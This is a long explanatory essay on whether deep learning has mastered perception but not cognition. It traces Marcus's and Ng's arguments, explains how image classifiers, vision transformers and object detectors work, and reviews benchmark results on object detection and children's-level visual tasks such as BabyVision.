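# Perception versus cognition in deep learning

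## Where the division between perception and cognition comes from

Deep learning builds software by adjusting a network of simple numerical units to fit a large set of examples, instead of having a programmer write the rules. It has been the best-known technique in artificial intelligence since about 2012, and for most of that time people have argued about which parts of intelligence it can supply, usually distinguishing perception from cognition. Perception is working out what is present, where it is and what shape it has, from images or other sensory input. Cognition is using that information, together with stored knowledge, to infer, plan, compare and explain. Critics in the 2010s tended to think that deep learning had made real progress on perception but very little on cognition.

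### The claim

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had also co-founded a machine-learning company, was the critic who pressed this hardest. He made the argument in a TEDxCERN talk, *Why toddlers are smarter than computers*. CERN's notice for a panel with the speakers, *The fully-automated human* (2016), dates the event to 5 November 2016. Marcus said that intelligence is not homogeneous. He listed perception, common sense, planning, analogy, language and reasoning, and said that AI's enormous progress had come "really just in one piece", perception. He thought even that piece was unfinished. A network could learn to pick out Tiger Woods from photographs, but shown a dog bench-pressing a barbell, it would at best name the dog and the barbell without identifying the scene as odd.

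He soon narrowed the piece. At a summit in June 2017, according to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), he credited deep learning with "certain aspects of perception, particularly categorization", and added that perception is more than categorization. An undated talk goes the same way: in the summary that accompanies O'Reilly's *AI needs a training reboot*, deep learning's main focus is perception, and within perception only object recognition. (The wording there is the publisher's paraphrase.)

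Tests can distinguish the broad claim, that deep learning has mastered perception as a whole, from the narrow one, that it has mastered only the naming of objects. If the broad claim is true, a good network should also recover how far away things are, how they are shaped and what lies behind what, whereas a network that can only name objects could label everything in a photograph without recovering the space it depicts.

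Marcus (2018) gave the fullest written version of the division in *Deep Learning*, which listed ten limits of the technique. Among them were its need for large amounts of data, its weak transfer to altered problems, its difficulty with inferences that go beyond a text, and its inability to tell causes from correlations. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with symbolic AI, the older tradition of programs that manipulate explicit variables and rules. The networks would do "perceptual classification" and the symbols would be used for inference and abstraction. The division was therefore both a judgment of deep learning and an engineering proposal, and it implied a prediction that abilities on the cognition side would require a different kind of machinery.

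### How a network learns from labelled images

A unit in a neural network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Units sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers, as Marcus pointed out. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness and colour of every pixel, and the last layer produces a score for each category, such as "dog" or "barbell".

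At the start the weights are random and so are the scores. Training then repeats a short cycle. The network receives an image that a person has labelled, and produces its scores. A formula turns the mismatch between the scores and the label into a single number, the loss *L*. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for each weight *w*, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

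$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where η sets the size of the step. After enough images the network gives the right label for most pictures in the training set and, if things go well, for new pictures that resemble them.

A convolutional network adds one constraint, which Yann LeCun introduced in the late 1980s. Its early layers slide small filters, grids of perhaps three by three weights, across the whole image. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a patch of even brightness, the products of weights and brightness cancel and the output is zero. On a patch that is dark (0) at the left and bright (1) at the right, the output is 3, which indicates a vertical edge. Because the same nine weights apply everywhere, the network doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each part of the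 image, and it can still recognize an object that has shifted across the frame. The weights are learned in training rather than chosen by the designer. Further layers combine edges into curves and curves into parts, until the top layer responds to whole objects.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published the network that made the method famous. It had 60 million weights and about 650,000 units. According to Marcus, it trained on roughly a million images from about a thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. The researchers added shifted, mirrored and brightened copies of each image to the training data.

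The output is a choice from a fixed list, with no information about position, distance or whether the scene makes sense. It also depends heavily on the training examples, and the clearest illustration is an experiment that used no pictures. In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, with the numbers written in binary, and showed them only even numbers. They copied unfamiliar even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so training had never required the output unit for the last digit to switch on. The network had learned what fitted the cases it saw, rather than the general rule "copy the input", which a person infers from a handful of cases. Those networks had at most three layers and no convolution, so the result does not necessarily apply to larger ones, but it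 shows what Marcus meant by failure outside the training data.

### The one-second rule

Four days after the talk at CERN, the *Harvard Business Review* published Andrew Ng's *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), which drew the boundary more hopefully. Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, offered executives a rule of thumb: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts. Fortune (2017) reported him making much the same point two months later.

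In an April 2017 lecture, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Marcus rewrote the rule in a form he called more honest and "definitely less pithy". If a task takes a person less than a second and developers can gather an enormous amount of directly relevant data, AI has "a fighting chance", provided the test data do not differ too much from the training data and the domain does not change much over time. He added that this is rarely the case for real-world problems. The problem he described is now called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

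Marcus's example was a captioning system from Google. It correctly described young people playing Frisbee and a man on a motorcycle, but it described a parking sign covered in stickers as a refrigerator full of food and drinks. The error is good evidence that such systems are unreliable, but weaker evidence against Ng's rule, because Marcus conceded that the sign was harder and that most of his listeners would work it out "eventually". The two men also disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Ng had called the need for huge amounts of data an Achilles' heel of the method, and had written that human intelligence does much more than map an input A to a response B.

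The more interesting difference is in what each of them sorted by. Ng's rule sorts tasks by how long a person needs; the division between perception and cognition sorts them by kind, and the two orderings do not match. Among the questions that Marcus offered as beyond deep learning was whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Nobody needs a full second for that, yet answering it is common sense and not sight. (An older observation, Moravec's paradox, has perception as the hard part for machines and so runs against both.)

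### How a language model takes in a picture

Both men were describing networks that turned one kind of input into one kind of answer. Much of the later evidence comes from multimodal models, which are large language models that also accept images or video. A large language model is a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and its layers process sequences of these vectors. To give the model a picture, engineers have to convert the picture into the same kind of vectors.

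A common way to feed an image to a language model builds on the vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google described in 2020. Software cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. The network multiplies those numbers by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch and adds a code for the patch's place in the grid. Several layers then update each patch's vector using all the others, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can come to encode that the fur belongs to a dog. Another learned step, in some models just one matrix, converts the results into vectors of the length the language model takes. These vectors, called image tokens, go into the sequence alongside the words of the user's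 question, and the model produces its answer one text token at a time.

The model learns to use the image patches by training on pictures paired with text, first captions and then questions with answers. Some designs compress the patches into fewer tokens, some cut a large image into tiles, and some train one network on text and images from the start. The companies behind the largest models publish few details about their designs.

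Nothing in the recipe forces the model to build a list of objects with coordinates or a map of distances. The language model has access to such information only to the extent that training made the vectors carry it, and captions seldom mention that a cup is forty centimetres behind a plate. The recipe also does not clearly separate perception from cognition. When a multimodal model answers a question about a photograph wrongly, the answer alone does not show whether the image tokens lacked the necessary information or the later layers used it poorly.

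### Seeing and thinking in people

Perception is hardly easier to separate from cognition in human minds. In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument for a sharp division. He argued that perceptual systems are modules, which work quickly, automatically, and without access to most of what the person knows. Visual illusions are the standard evidence. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. If beliefs could affect vision, the illusion should fade.

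Others think that beliefs do affect perception. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported in 1947 that children overestimated the size of coins, and poorer children more so, which suggested that a coin's value changed how big it looked. In 2016, Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that the many experiments of this kind had mostly measured judgement, memory or guesses about what the experimenter wanted, and had not shown any change in sight itself. The philosopher Ned Block instead separates perception from thought by the format of the information, and holds that perception is picture-like while thought uses concepts. The dispute lasts partly because borderline cases are so ordinary. For example, a person might see that a glass is about to fall, or might see the glass and infer the fall, and an experiment on reaction times would not obviously settle which.

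Marcus knew that the line between perception and cognition was not sharp. Scene perception, he wrote, "seamlessly integrates direct sensory information with complex abstractions" about objects and lighting. At CERN, he used the bench-pressing dog to show what was missing beyond simple categorisation. In the lecture five months later, he remarked that viewers infer what is going on as well as identifying the parts, but he credited this to perception, concluding that "your perceptual system" is far ahead of AI. Whether perception is solved and cognition is missing therefore depends on how one classifies the inferences that people make at a glance, so it is safer to test abilities one at a time.

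### Benchmarks and human baselines

Researchers usually test models with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items with known answers and a scoring rule. In the simplest case, they run a model on the items and report the share it gets right. To interpret that share, they need a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options. The closest thing to a ceiling is the human baseline, the score people get on the same items.

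Human baselines differ between crowd workers paid by the item, undergraduates and specialists, and between an average person and the majority vote of ten. On ImageNet, the figure that became the human level was an error rate of about 5%, which Olga Russakovsky and colleagues reported in 2015. It came from one practised annotator who had labelled 1,500 images, so "better than humans" meant better than that one person. A second annotator, with less practice and fewer images, was wrong 12% of the time. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among five guesses.

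Small tests also carry plain sampling error. For a score *p* on *n* independent items the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

so a model that gets 80% of 100 items right has a standard error of four percentage points, and a rival at 84% may be no better at all.

A larger worry is that a score does not show how the model reached its answers. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions by marking words in a passage. As Marcus recounts, when they inserted a distracting sentence that no attentive reader would fall for, average accuracy dropped from 75% to 36%. The original 75% was measured correctly, but much of it evidently came from matching words. Scores can also mislead if test items leaked into the training data, or if the best models all score so near the top that the test no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. And an average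 does not show how serious the errors are. Marcus observed that being wrong one time in 40 is a nuisance in a recommender but much more serious in a pedestrian detector.

No benchmark covers intelligence as a whole. In the same lecture, Marcus wanted to plot the field's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities, but he had to invent the data points because nobody had agreed on a measure. In 2018 he suggested testing AI with open-ended questions about an arbitrary video, school science problems that a web search cannot answer, games in which skill at one must carry over to another, and the task of having a robot assemble shelves from the instructions. He expected no single test to be enough.

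His list of six abilities has to be adjusted before it can be checked this way. Perception has to be split, because the narrow claim depends on the difference between naming objects and grasping a scene. Language and reasoning are combined, because they are hard to test separately. That gives eight abilities: finding objects in a flat image, doing small visual tasks that people find trivial, measuring depth and shape in three dimensions, answering questions about the layout of a scene, using common sense about people and objects, planning a sequence of actions, working with analogies and abstract patterns, and reasoning in language and mathematics.

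## Finding objects in a flat image

Object detection is the task of naming each object in an image and drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around it. The classifiers of 2012 did not give positions. Of the eight abilities, detection is the closest to what Marcus conceded deep learning could do, so it should be the one networks are most likely to have mastered.

### From region proposals to set prediction

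A detector returns a list in which each entry has a category, the four coordinates of a box, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The length of the list isn't known in advance, since a photograph might contain one dog or ninety apples, but most networks have a fixed number of outputs. Engineers handled this by having the network score far more boxes than there could be objects and then discarding most of them.

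The classic design takes four steps. A convolutional network first turns the image into a coarse grid of features, where each cell holds a few hundred numbers describing its part of the picture and some of the surroundings. The detector then places a set of stock rectangles, known as anchors, at every cell: some tall, some wide, some large. For each anchor, the network outputs a score for every category, plus corrections that shift and stretch the rectangle to fit the object. If the anchor has its centre at *x*ₐ and a width of *w*ₐ, and the network outputs the corrections *t*ₓ and *t*_w, the new box has

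$$x = x_a + w_a t_x, \qquad w = w_a e^{t_w}$$

and the same formulas give the vertical position and the height.

A detector usually draws about a dozen overlapping boxes around a single dog, so the last step removes duplicates. This step, called non-maximum suppression, is ordinary code with no learned parts. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same category that overlaps it by more than a fixed amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. It works badly in crowds, because the boxes around two people hugging can overlap as much as two boxes around one person.

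Researchers took a few years to arrive at this design. R-CNN, which Ross Girshick and colleagues published in 2014, used an older algorithm to propose about 2,000 regions per image and ran a convolutional network on each one separately, which was very slow. Faster R-CNN (2015) computed the features once for the whole image and used a small network to propose the regions. In the same year, Joseph Redmon and colleagues dropped the proposal stage. Their detector, YOLO ("you only look once"), divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicted boxes and categories for all the cells in a single pass. It was fast enough for live video but less accurate, particularly on small objects close together.

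DETR, the "detection transformer" that Nicolas Carion and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, needs neither anchors nor the removal of duplicates. It feeds the image features into a transformer along with a hundred learned vectors called object queries. Each query collects information from the whole image and from the other queries, then outputs either one box or "no object". The trick is in the training. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes it as set prediction with one-to-one matching: for every training image, an algorithm pairs each labelled object *y*ᵢ with a different query, and chooses the pairing σ that has the lowest total mismatch *C* in category and position:

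$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_i C\big(y_i, \hat{y}_{\sigma(i)}\big)$$

In a picture of three dogs, three queries are each matched to one dog, and the other 97 add to the loss unless they output "no object". A second box around the same dog therefore increases the loss, so the network learns not to produce one.

The original DETR was slow to train. Deformable DETR (2021) trained roughly ten times faster because each query uses only a few points around its target, and RT-DETR reached real-time speed in 2024, according to the survey *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026). The DETR and YOLO families have since converged somewhat, and YOLO26 (2026), like DETR, can output its final boxes without a clean-up step.

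### Scoring a box

A predicted box almost never matches the labelled one exactly, so a test needs a rule for what is close enough. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

If a predicted box and the true box are both 100 by 100 pixels, and the prediction is 20 pixels too far to the right, they overlap in an area of 80 by 100, or 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 ≈ 0.67. The prediction is counted as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. A box this size can be up to 33 whole pixels off to the side and still pass at 0.5, but at most 2 to pass at 0.95.

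Once the threshold is set, precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Raising one tends to lower the other, because a detector that reports only its most confident boxes makes few mistakes but misses many objects. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) at one confidence setting, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Average precision (AP) covers all the settings. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the confidence cut-off drops. Suppose a photograph contains three cups and a detector returns four boxes, which are right, wrong, right and wrong in order of confidence. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first cup and 2/3 when it finds the second. It never finds the third, which counts as 0, so AP is (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56.

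The usual dataset is COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 categories and a validation set of 5,000 images. Its main score is computed by taking the AP for each category at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and averaging the results. A detector that scores 60 may find well over 60% of the objects, because some of its boxes may be too loose for the stricter thresholds. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) warns that software that computes a metric of the same name can give a different number from COCO's official code.

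### What specialist detectors score

Specialist models, meaning networks built and trained for one task, have improved a great deal on COCO. In the comparison by Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, a Faster R-CNN has an AP of 38.4, an early DETR 41.5, and a large descendant of DETR called DINO 59.6. The fast detectors intended for live video have now caught up with that. The largest version of RF-DETR scores 59.9 in a table in *YOLO26* (2026), and the best of a new family in *GTR* (2026), from September, scores 59.4. (Larger and slower networks go somewhat higher.)

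RF-DETR scores 78.2 when only the 0.5 threshold is used, so nearly half of its overall shortfall from 100 comes from boxes that are in about the right place but not tight enough.

All of these detectors choose from a fixed list of categories. Open-vocabulary detectors instead take a phrase such as "striped cat" and look for whatever it describes. The best-documented one is *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), which Meta released with its code. It is a DETR-style detector that takes an image and a phrase and returns a box and an exact outline, or mask, for every match. One extra learned token is used only to estimate whether the object is in the image at all, which leaves the queries to locate it. SAM 3 was not trained on COCO's own labels, but its box AP on COCO is 56.4, close to that of detectors that were.

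Meta's team also built a harder test with 207,000 different phrases, including many for things that are absent from the image. The score is the F1 for the objects found, multiplied by a correlation that measures how well the model judges whether the thing is present, so inventing objects lowers the score. On the part of the test that three people had labelled independently, SAM 3, the best open detector of late 2025, scores 55.7 for its boxes, about three quarters of the estimated human score of 74.0. People score well below 100 because they disagree about what counts as a "large" bowl or whether a mirror includes its frame.

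### What general-purpose models score

Until recently, few people would have used a generalist model, which does many tasks on instruction, as an object detector. Jiang and colleagues explain that multimodal language models detect objects poorly because they have to write out each box's coordinates as tokens, and ordinary training treats a coordinate that is one step off as just as wrong as one that is hundreds of steps off. The models they tested in 2025 often drew one oversized box around several objects, or repeated the same box with tiny shifts. On their test of crowded photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had an F1 of 1.1 out of 100.

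Less than a year later, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 28 September 2026) reported very different results. The team, mostly at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), tested six generalist models on 34 capabilities using 55 benchmarks. Every model received the same images and instructions, and ran at the strongest suitable reasoning setting. The team compared their scores with those of a specialist model, an earlier generalist or people, depending on what was available. Three of the 34 capabilities involve finding things in flat images. Detection means boxing every object of the requested categories, grounding means locating whatever a phrase describes, and segmentation means outlining it pixel by pixel.

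| Model | Detection (F1 at IoU 0.5) | Grounding | Segmentation (mean IoU of outlines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 89.1 | 93.1 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 87.0 | 87.7 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 69.7 | 79.6 | 56.6 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 67.7 | 77.4 | 41.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 46.5 | 82.5 | 47.3 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 31.1 | 87.0 | 70.9 |
| Reference | 78.4 (Rex-Omni) | 96.2 (people) | 77.0 (SAM 3 Agent) |

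Two generalists beat the specialist detector, which is a remarkable change. It is easy to read too much into it, though. The detection column is F1 at a single, lenient threshold and is not comparable with COCO's average precision. A score of 89.1 for Astra and 59.9 for RF-DETR says nothing about which of them is the better detector. (Jiang and colleagues had switched to F1 because language models don't provide reliable confidence scores, and AP can't be computed properly without those.)

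Rasheed and colleagues don't state which benchmark the detection row comes from. It is very probably Dense200, because that set is on their list and the reference score of 78.4 matches what Jiang and colleagues reported for Rex-Omni on it. Dense200 has only 200 images, but they average 91 boxes each, so it tests whether a model can list every object in a crowded image. Fable 5 locates a described object almost as well as Qwen does but has the worst detection score of the six, perhaps because it has more trouble producing a long list than seeing the objects. Rex-Omni had a similar problem at first. Its F1 on Dense200 rose from 60.2 to 78.4 after reinforcement learning that rewarded well-placed boxes and penalised surplus ones, and Jiang and colleagues found that its duplicate boxes largely disappeared.

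The specialist, Rex-Omni, is also unusual because it is a small multimodal language model, with 3 billion weights, trained to output coordinates. The comparison is therefore partly between a small language model and much larger ones. T-Rex2, a more traditional detector, gets 93.9 on Dense200, above Astra, if the user first draws a box around one example of each kind of object. The generalists presumably didn't have that help, but the result shows that specialists can score higher than 78.4. Likewise, the reference for segmentation, SAM 3 Agent, is an older generalist that calls SAM 3 as a tool. A model could beat it by understanding the request better or by producing better outlines.

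Another reason to treat the study with some care is that its text and main table don't always agree. The human score for grounding is 96.2 in the table and 96.0 in the text. More seriously, one passage agrees with the table that Astra scores 4.3 points above the specialist in segmentation, but a later one concludes that extra reasoning still can't close the gap to the specialist. Discrepancies of this size are too small to overturn the large differences in the detection column, but they could overturn a lead of a point or two elsewhere.

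### Whether detection is solved

High scores on ordinary photographs leave open how detectors cope with rare objects, odd settings and unfamiliar kinds of image.

Rare categories used to be a serious weakness but are now a moderate one for the best open-vocabulary models. The LVIS dataset has 1,203 categories, many with only a handful of examples, and its AP weights each category equally. SAM 3 gets 53.6 there, not far below its 56.4 on COCO. It does much worse on RF100-VL, a collection of specialised image sets, where its AP is 15.2 with no examples and 36.5 after training on ten. Carion and colleagues attribute this to specialised prompts that SAM 3 wasn't designed for. That's fair, but a user with unusual images would run into the same problem.

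*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that detectors have trouble with odd settings. Rosenfeld and colleagues cut an elephant out of a COCO photograph and pasted it at many different positions in a picture of a living room. A leading detector of the time often missed the elephant completely and once labelled it a chair. The detector also stopped detecting a cup and relabelled a chair as a couch, although the elephant wasn't touching either. Over 29 images, a pasted object disturbed the original detections at about 21% of positions, and at 4.5% of positions when it covered none of the other objects.

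These errors occur partly because a detector also responds to whatever surrounds the object. In the same paper, another detector labelled a half-hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the bounding box did not change the label, but when the researchers also blanked out the background inside the box, the label changed to "cat". Pasting also creates unnatural edges, so some of the errors may have come from the editing.

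In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) ran a much larger and better controlled version of this test on five detectors, from Faster R-CNN to YOLO26 and RF-DETR. They cut objects out of COCO images, filled in the holes, and put the objects back rotated, resized or moved, or placed them on a new background. Moving an object within its own image did little harm. Rotating it cut AP to 57% of its normal level on average and nearly doubled the number of missed objects. New natural backgrounds increased missed objects by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector.

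Those percentages are relative to the number of objects the detectors already missed, so they sound more dramatic than they are. But they do show a problem that AP hides, since Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its AP even though its misses more than tripled. False alarms mostly fell, which means the detectors tended to return nothing where the object was instead of naming it wrongly. For a car or a security camera, that's arguably the worse error. A similar pattern appeared in unedited COCO photographs, so the editing can't be the whole explanation. Training on altered images recovered part of the loss.

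Whether a detector finds an object can depend on where the object is in the image. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, consistently missed a computer-generated robot in certain parts of a street scene and found it in others.

The evidence on distribution shift is more mixed. *DASH* (2025) reported a detector that failed to recognise plush mice and coloured eggs. SAM 3 seems to have largely overcome this sort of shift. Its AP on COCO-O, which shows familiar categories in forms such as paintings, cartoons and sketches, is 55.7, almost the same as on COCO. The same comparison includes two versions of OWLv2, an older open-vocabulary detector. The version partly trained on LVIS drops from 46.1 on COCO to 23.9 on COCO-O, while the plain version rises from 38.2 to 42.4. Zlotnikov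 and colleagues didn't test SAM 3 or any of the large generalists, so their study doesn't show whether these models' broader training also protects them against a strange background.

Generalist models still do poorly when the type of image changes altogether. When Rasheed and colleagues tested the generalists on locating things in satellite and aerial pictures, Astra came first with an average overlap of 26.4, while the specialist scored 75.5. On two-dimensional medical images, Astra scored 61.5 and the specialist 81.8. The specialists' scores suggest that the information is in the image and that a network can learn to extract it. The generalists probably haven't been trained on enough pictures of these kinds.

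Finally, some of the remaining errors on COCO are mistakes in its labels. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel the 5,000 validation images, marking every object they could find and drawing new boxes. At least 11 people then judged the category of each object. The number of labelled objects rose 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Compared with the new labels, the old ones had missing boxes equal to 44% of the original total and misplaced boxes equal to 21%, but wrong categories in only 0.7% of cases.

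Most of the missing objects are small, and some are missing because COCO draws one box around a group. The missing boxes fall to 7% and the misplaced ones to 9.5% if one counts only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed. Even so, a detector loses precision when it correctly boxes an unlabelled cup, and a perfect box fails the 0.95 threshold if the labelled box is misplaced. A flawless detector would therefore score below 100 on COCO, by an amount nobody has established.

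The order of the models stayed largely the same with the corrected labels, so COCO is still useful for ranking detectors. But *RePOPE* (2025) found that correcting COCO's labels substantially changed the ranking on POPE, a benchmark that asks multimodal models whether an object is present. Better labels also make better detectors. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) added over 200,000 labels for small objects to COCO, and models trained on the improved version did better on four validation sets.

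I would call detection solved, then, only with qualifications about which objects and which images.

### Why the task suited deep learning

Detection is an unusually good fit for Ng's one-second rule with the conditions that Marcus added. People do it at a glance, and developers can get enormous amounts of directly relevant data, because drawing a box takes seconds and no expertise, and annotators rarely disagree about the category. For SAM 3, Meta's team collected 52 million masks with human and automatic checks, then generated another 1.4 billion automatically. Language models trained to check the masks roughly doubled the speed of the work. Marcus's other condition was that the test data shouldn't differ too much from the training data. The worst results above, on rotated objects and satellite images, are mostly cases that don't meet this condition.

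The pixels inside the box are also usually enough to identify the object, which suits convolutional filters because they build up from small patches. In the experiments by Zlotnikov and colleagues, enlarging an object slightly improved detection and shrinking it made detection much worse, as one would expect if detectors depend on the object's own pixels. The cat that became a zebra shows that they also use the surroundings, but a detector can get most boxes right without working out what is happening in the scene.

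The scoring is also lenient. Each box is scored separately, so one mistake doesn't affect the score for the others, and at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5 a box can be off by a third of its width and still count as correct. At 0.95, Rex-Omni's F1 on Dense200 falls from 78.4 to 10.3, and that of the large DINO detector on COCO falls from 75.6 to 25.4. Rasheed and colleagues give no score for Astra at the stricter threshold, so it is unknown how precisely Astra places its boxes. Even a perfectly tight box around a cup doesn't show how far away the cup is.

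## Visual tasks that are easy for people and hard for models

A model that can draw a box around every cup in a photograph may still fail at tasks people do just by looking, such as following one cable through a tangle or seeing which of four similar pieces fits a gap. These tasks are as much a part of perception as object detection is, even though they often involve no objects worth naming.

In 2024, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues published BlindTest, a set of seven visual tasks that people find easy, in *Vision language models are blind*. The tasks used plain drawings of lines, circles, letters and grids, and included counting how often two coloured lines cross and judging whether two circles overlap. Four leading models of the time averaged less than 60% accuracy. The next year, Shmuel Berman and Jia Deng found that newer models, including some that did well on simple figures,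 still failed when they had to combine evidence from distant parts of an image, a failure the two researchers called tunnel vision.

### BabyVision

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared models with people much more systematically in *BabyVision*. They took 22 types of task from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, gathered about 4,000 suitable images from the internet, and removed any that depended on reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on every answer. The final 388 questions fall into four groups: spotting fine differences, tracking lines and paths, spatial perception, and recognising patterns. About two thirds have no answer options, so guessing adds little to a score.

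Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

One of the tracking questions shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a long winding line to a blue, yellow or green bin. The lines cross, and the task is to say which bin each item goes into. In its written reasoning, Gemini traced the cup's line left, down and along the bottom to the green bin, but the correct bin was blue. It had switched lines at a crossing, so it also sent the apple core to the wrong bin. Guessing would get this question right one time in six. Across all the line-connecting questions, adults scored 89.5%, GPT-5.2 31.6% and Gemini 13.2%.

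In another type of question, the viewer counts the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones that must be inferred. For example, a staircase with columns three, two and one blocks high has six blocks. Only three are visible from the front, but the viewer can infer the others because the upper blocks need something to stand on. Adults made no mistakes on these questions. Gemini scored 20.5%, and every other model did worse.

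The 388 questions are split into 22 types, or about 18 per type, so a score near 50% on one type has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The failures on lines and blocks are far too large to be sampling error, but sampling error could explain modest differences between types.

Chen and colleagues gave a short, 20-question version of the test to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school. On that version, Gemini scored higher than the average three-year-old and about 20 percentage points, or four questions, lower than the average six-year-old. The comparison with children is therefore weaker than they suggest when they write that even three-year-olds can do these tasks effortlessly.

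### Whether the detail is lost in words

Chen and colleagues think that models fail because they compress what they see into language. A person can compare two outlines directly, but a model that describes one piece as "compact" and another as having a "shoulder" loses the exact contour needed to answer. Similarly, a model turns a winding line into a list of directions, which doesn't show which branch continues the line at a crossing. The scores partly fit this account. The best model got 70% on patterns that rotate by a rule, which is easy to put into words, but the best score for finding two identical figures among near-copies was 26.5%, against 80% for adults.

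The evidence for this explanation is weak, though. It comes largely from the reasoning Gemini wrote before giving wrong answers, and such text may not reflect how the model reached them. The image tokens also remain available while the model writes, so it may not be relying only on its own description.

Chen and colleagues also adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which could answer by drawing on the picture. If language were the main obstacle, drawing should help. The best of the three generators got 18.3%, and none solved any of the maze or line-connecting questions. These results count somewhat against the language explanation, though they aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures because the models and scoring method were different.

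Changing how the model receives the image helps much more. *ResVision* (November 2026) describes a method that resizes the image and has the model inspect parts of it without losing the context. The table compares BabyVision scores averaged over four models with adult scores. The bottom row weights each group by its number of questions.

| Group of tasks | Questions | Adults | Four models, unaided | Same models with *ResVision* |
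|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine differences | 163 | 92.3 | 42.3 | 78.1 |
| Tracking | 83 | 94.6 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
| Spatial perception | 91 | 94.7 | 39.7 | 68.1 |
| Patterns | 51 | 97.8 | 64.1 | 90.4 |
| All | 388 | 94.1 | 44.0 | 71.5 |

Gains this large suggest that many of the errors occurred because the models didn't receive visual detail in a usable form. Tracking improved least, perhaps because following a line takes more than seeing it clearly.

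In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to crop and enlarge parts of an image before answering. The training used only screenshots of software and left the network that encodes images unchanged. They then tested the models on PerceptionBench, a set of 3,000 questions on ten perceptual skills that Zichao Lin and colleagues released in July 2026. Both models had first learned to crop by imitating a stronger model, and reinforcement learning then added about 3 points to one model's score and 7 to the other's. Since the encoder stayed the same, the improvement must have come from better choices about where to look or better use of the crops. When the researchers rewarded only correct final answers, accuracy rose on screenshots but fell on PerceptionBench. Accuracy rose on both when the reward also depended on whether the crops covered the target.

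### Later scores and the use of code

BabyVision scores rose quickly after January. In June 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI. Developers reported all four BabyVision results on the site themselves, and none was verified. The questions are public, and Chen's team also collected 1,400 training examples of the same kinds, so developers could prepare a model for these puzzles. A higher score may therefore reflect practice on mazes and block stacks more than better vision in general.

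To compare such figures, readers also need to know whether the model could run code. A model with access to Python can enlarge a region, pick out every pixel of one colour, or solve a maze by flood fill, which starts at the entrance and marks each connected stretch of corridor until it reaches an exit. The score then measures the model and its programs together, so it can show that an AI system can do the task, but not that the model can follow a line by looking at it.

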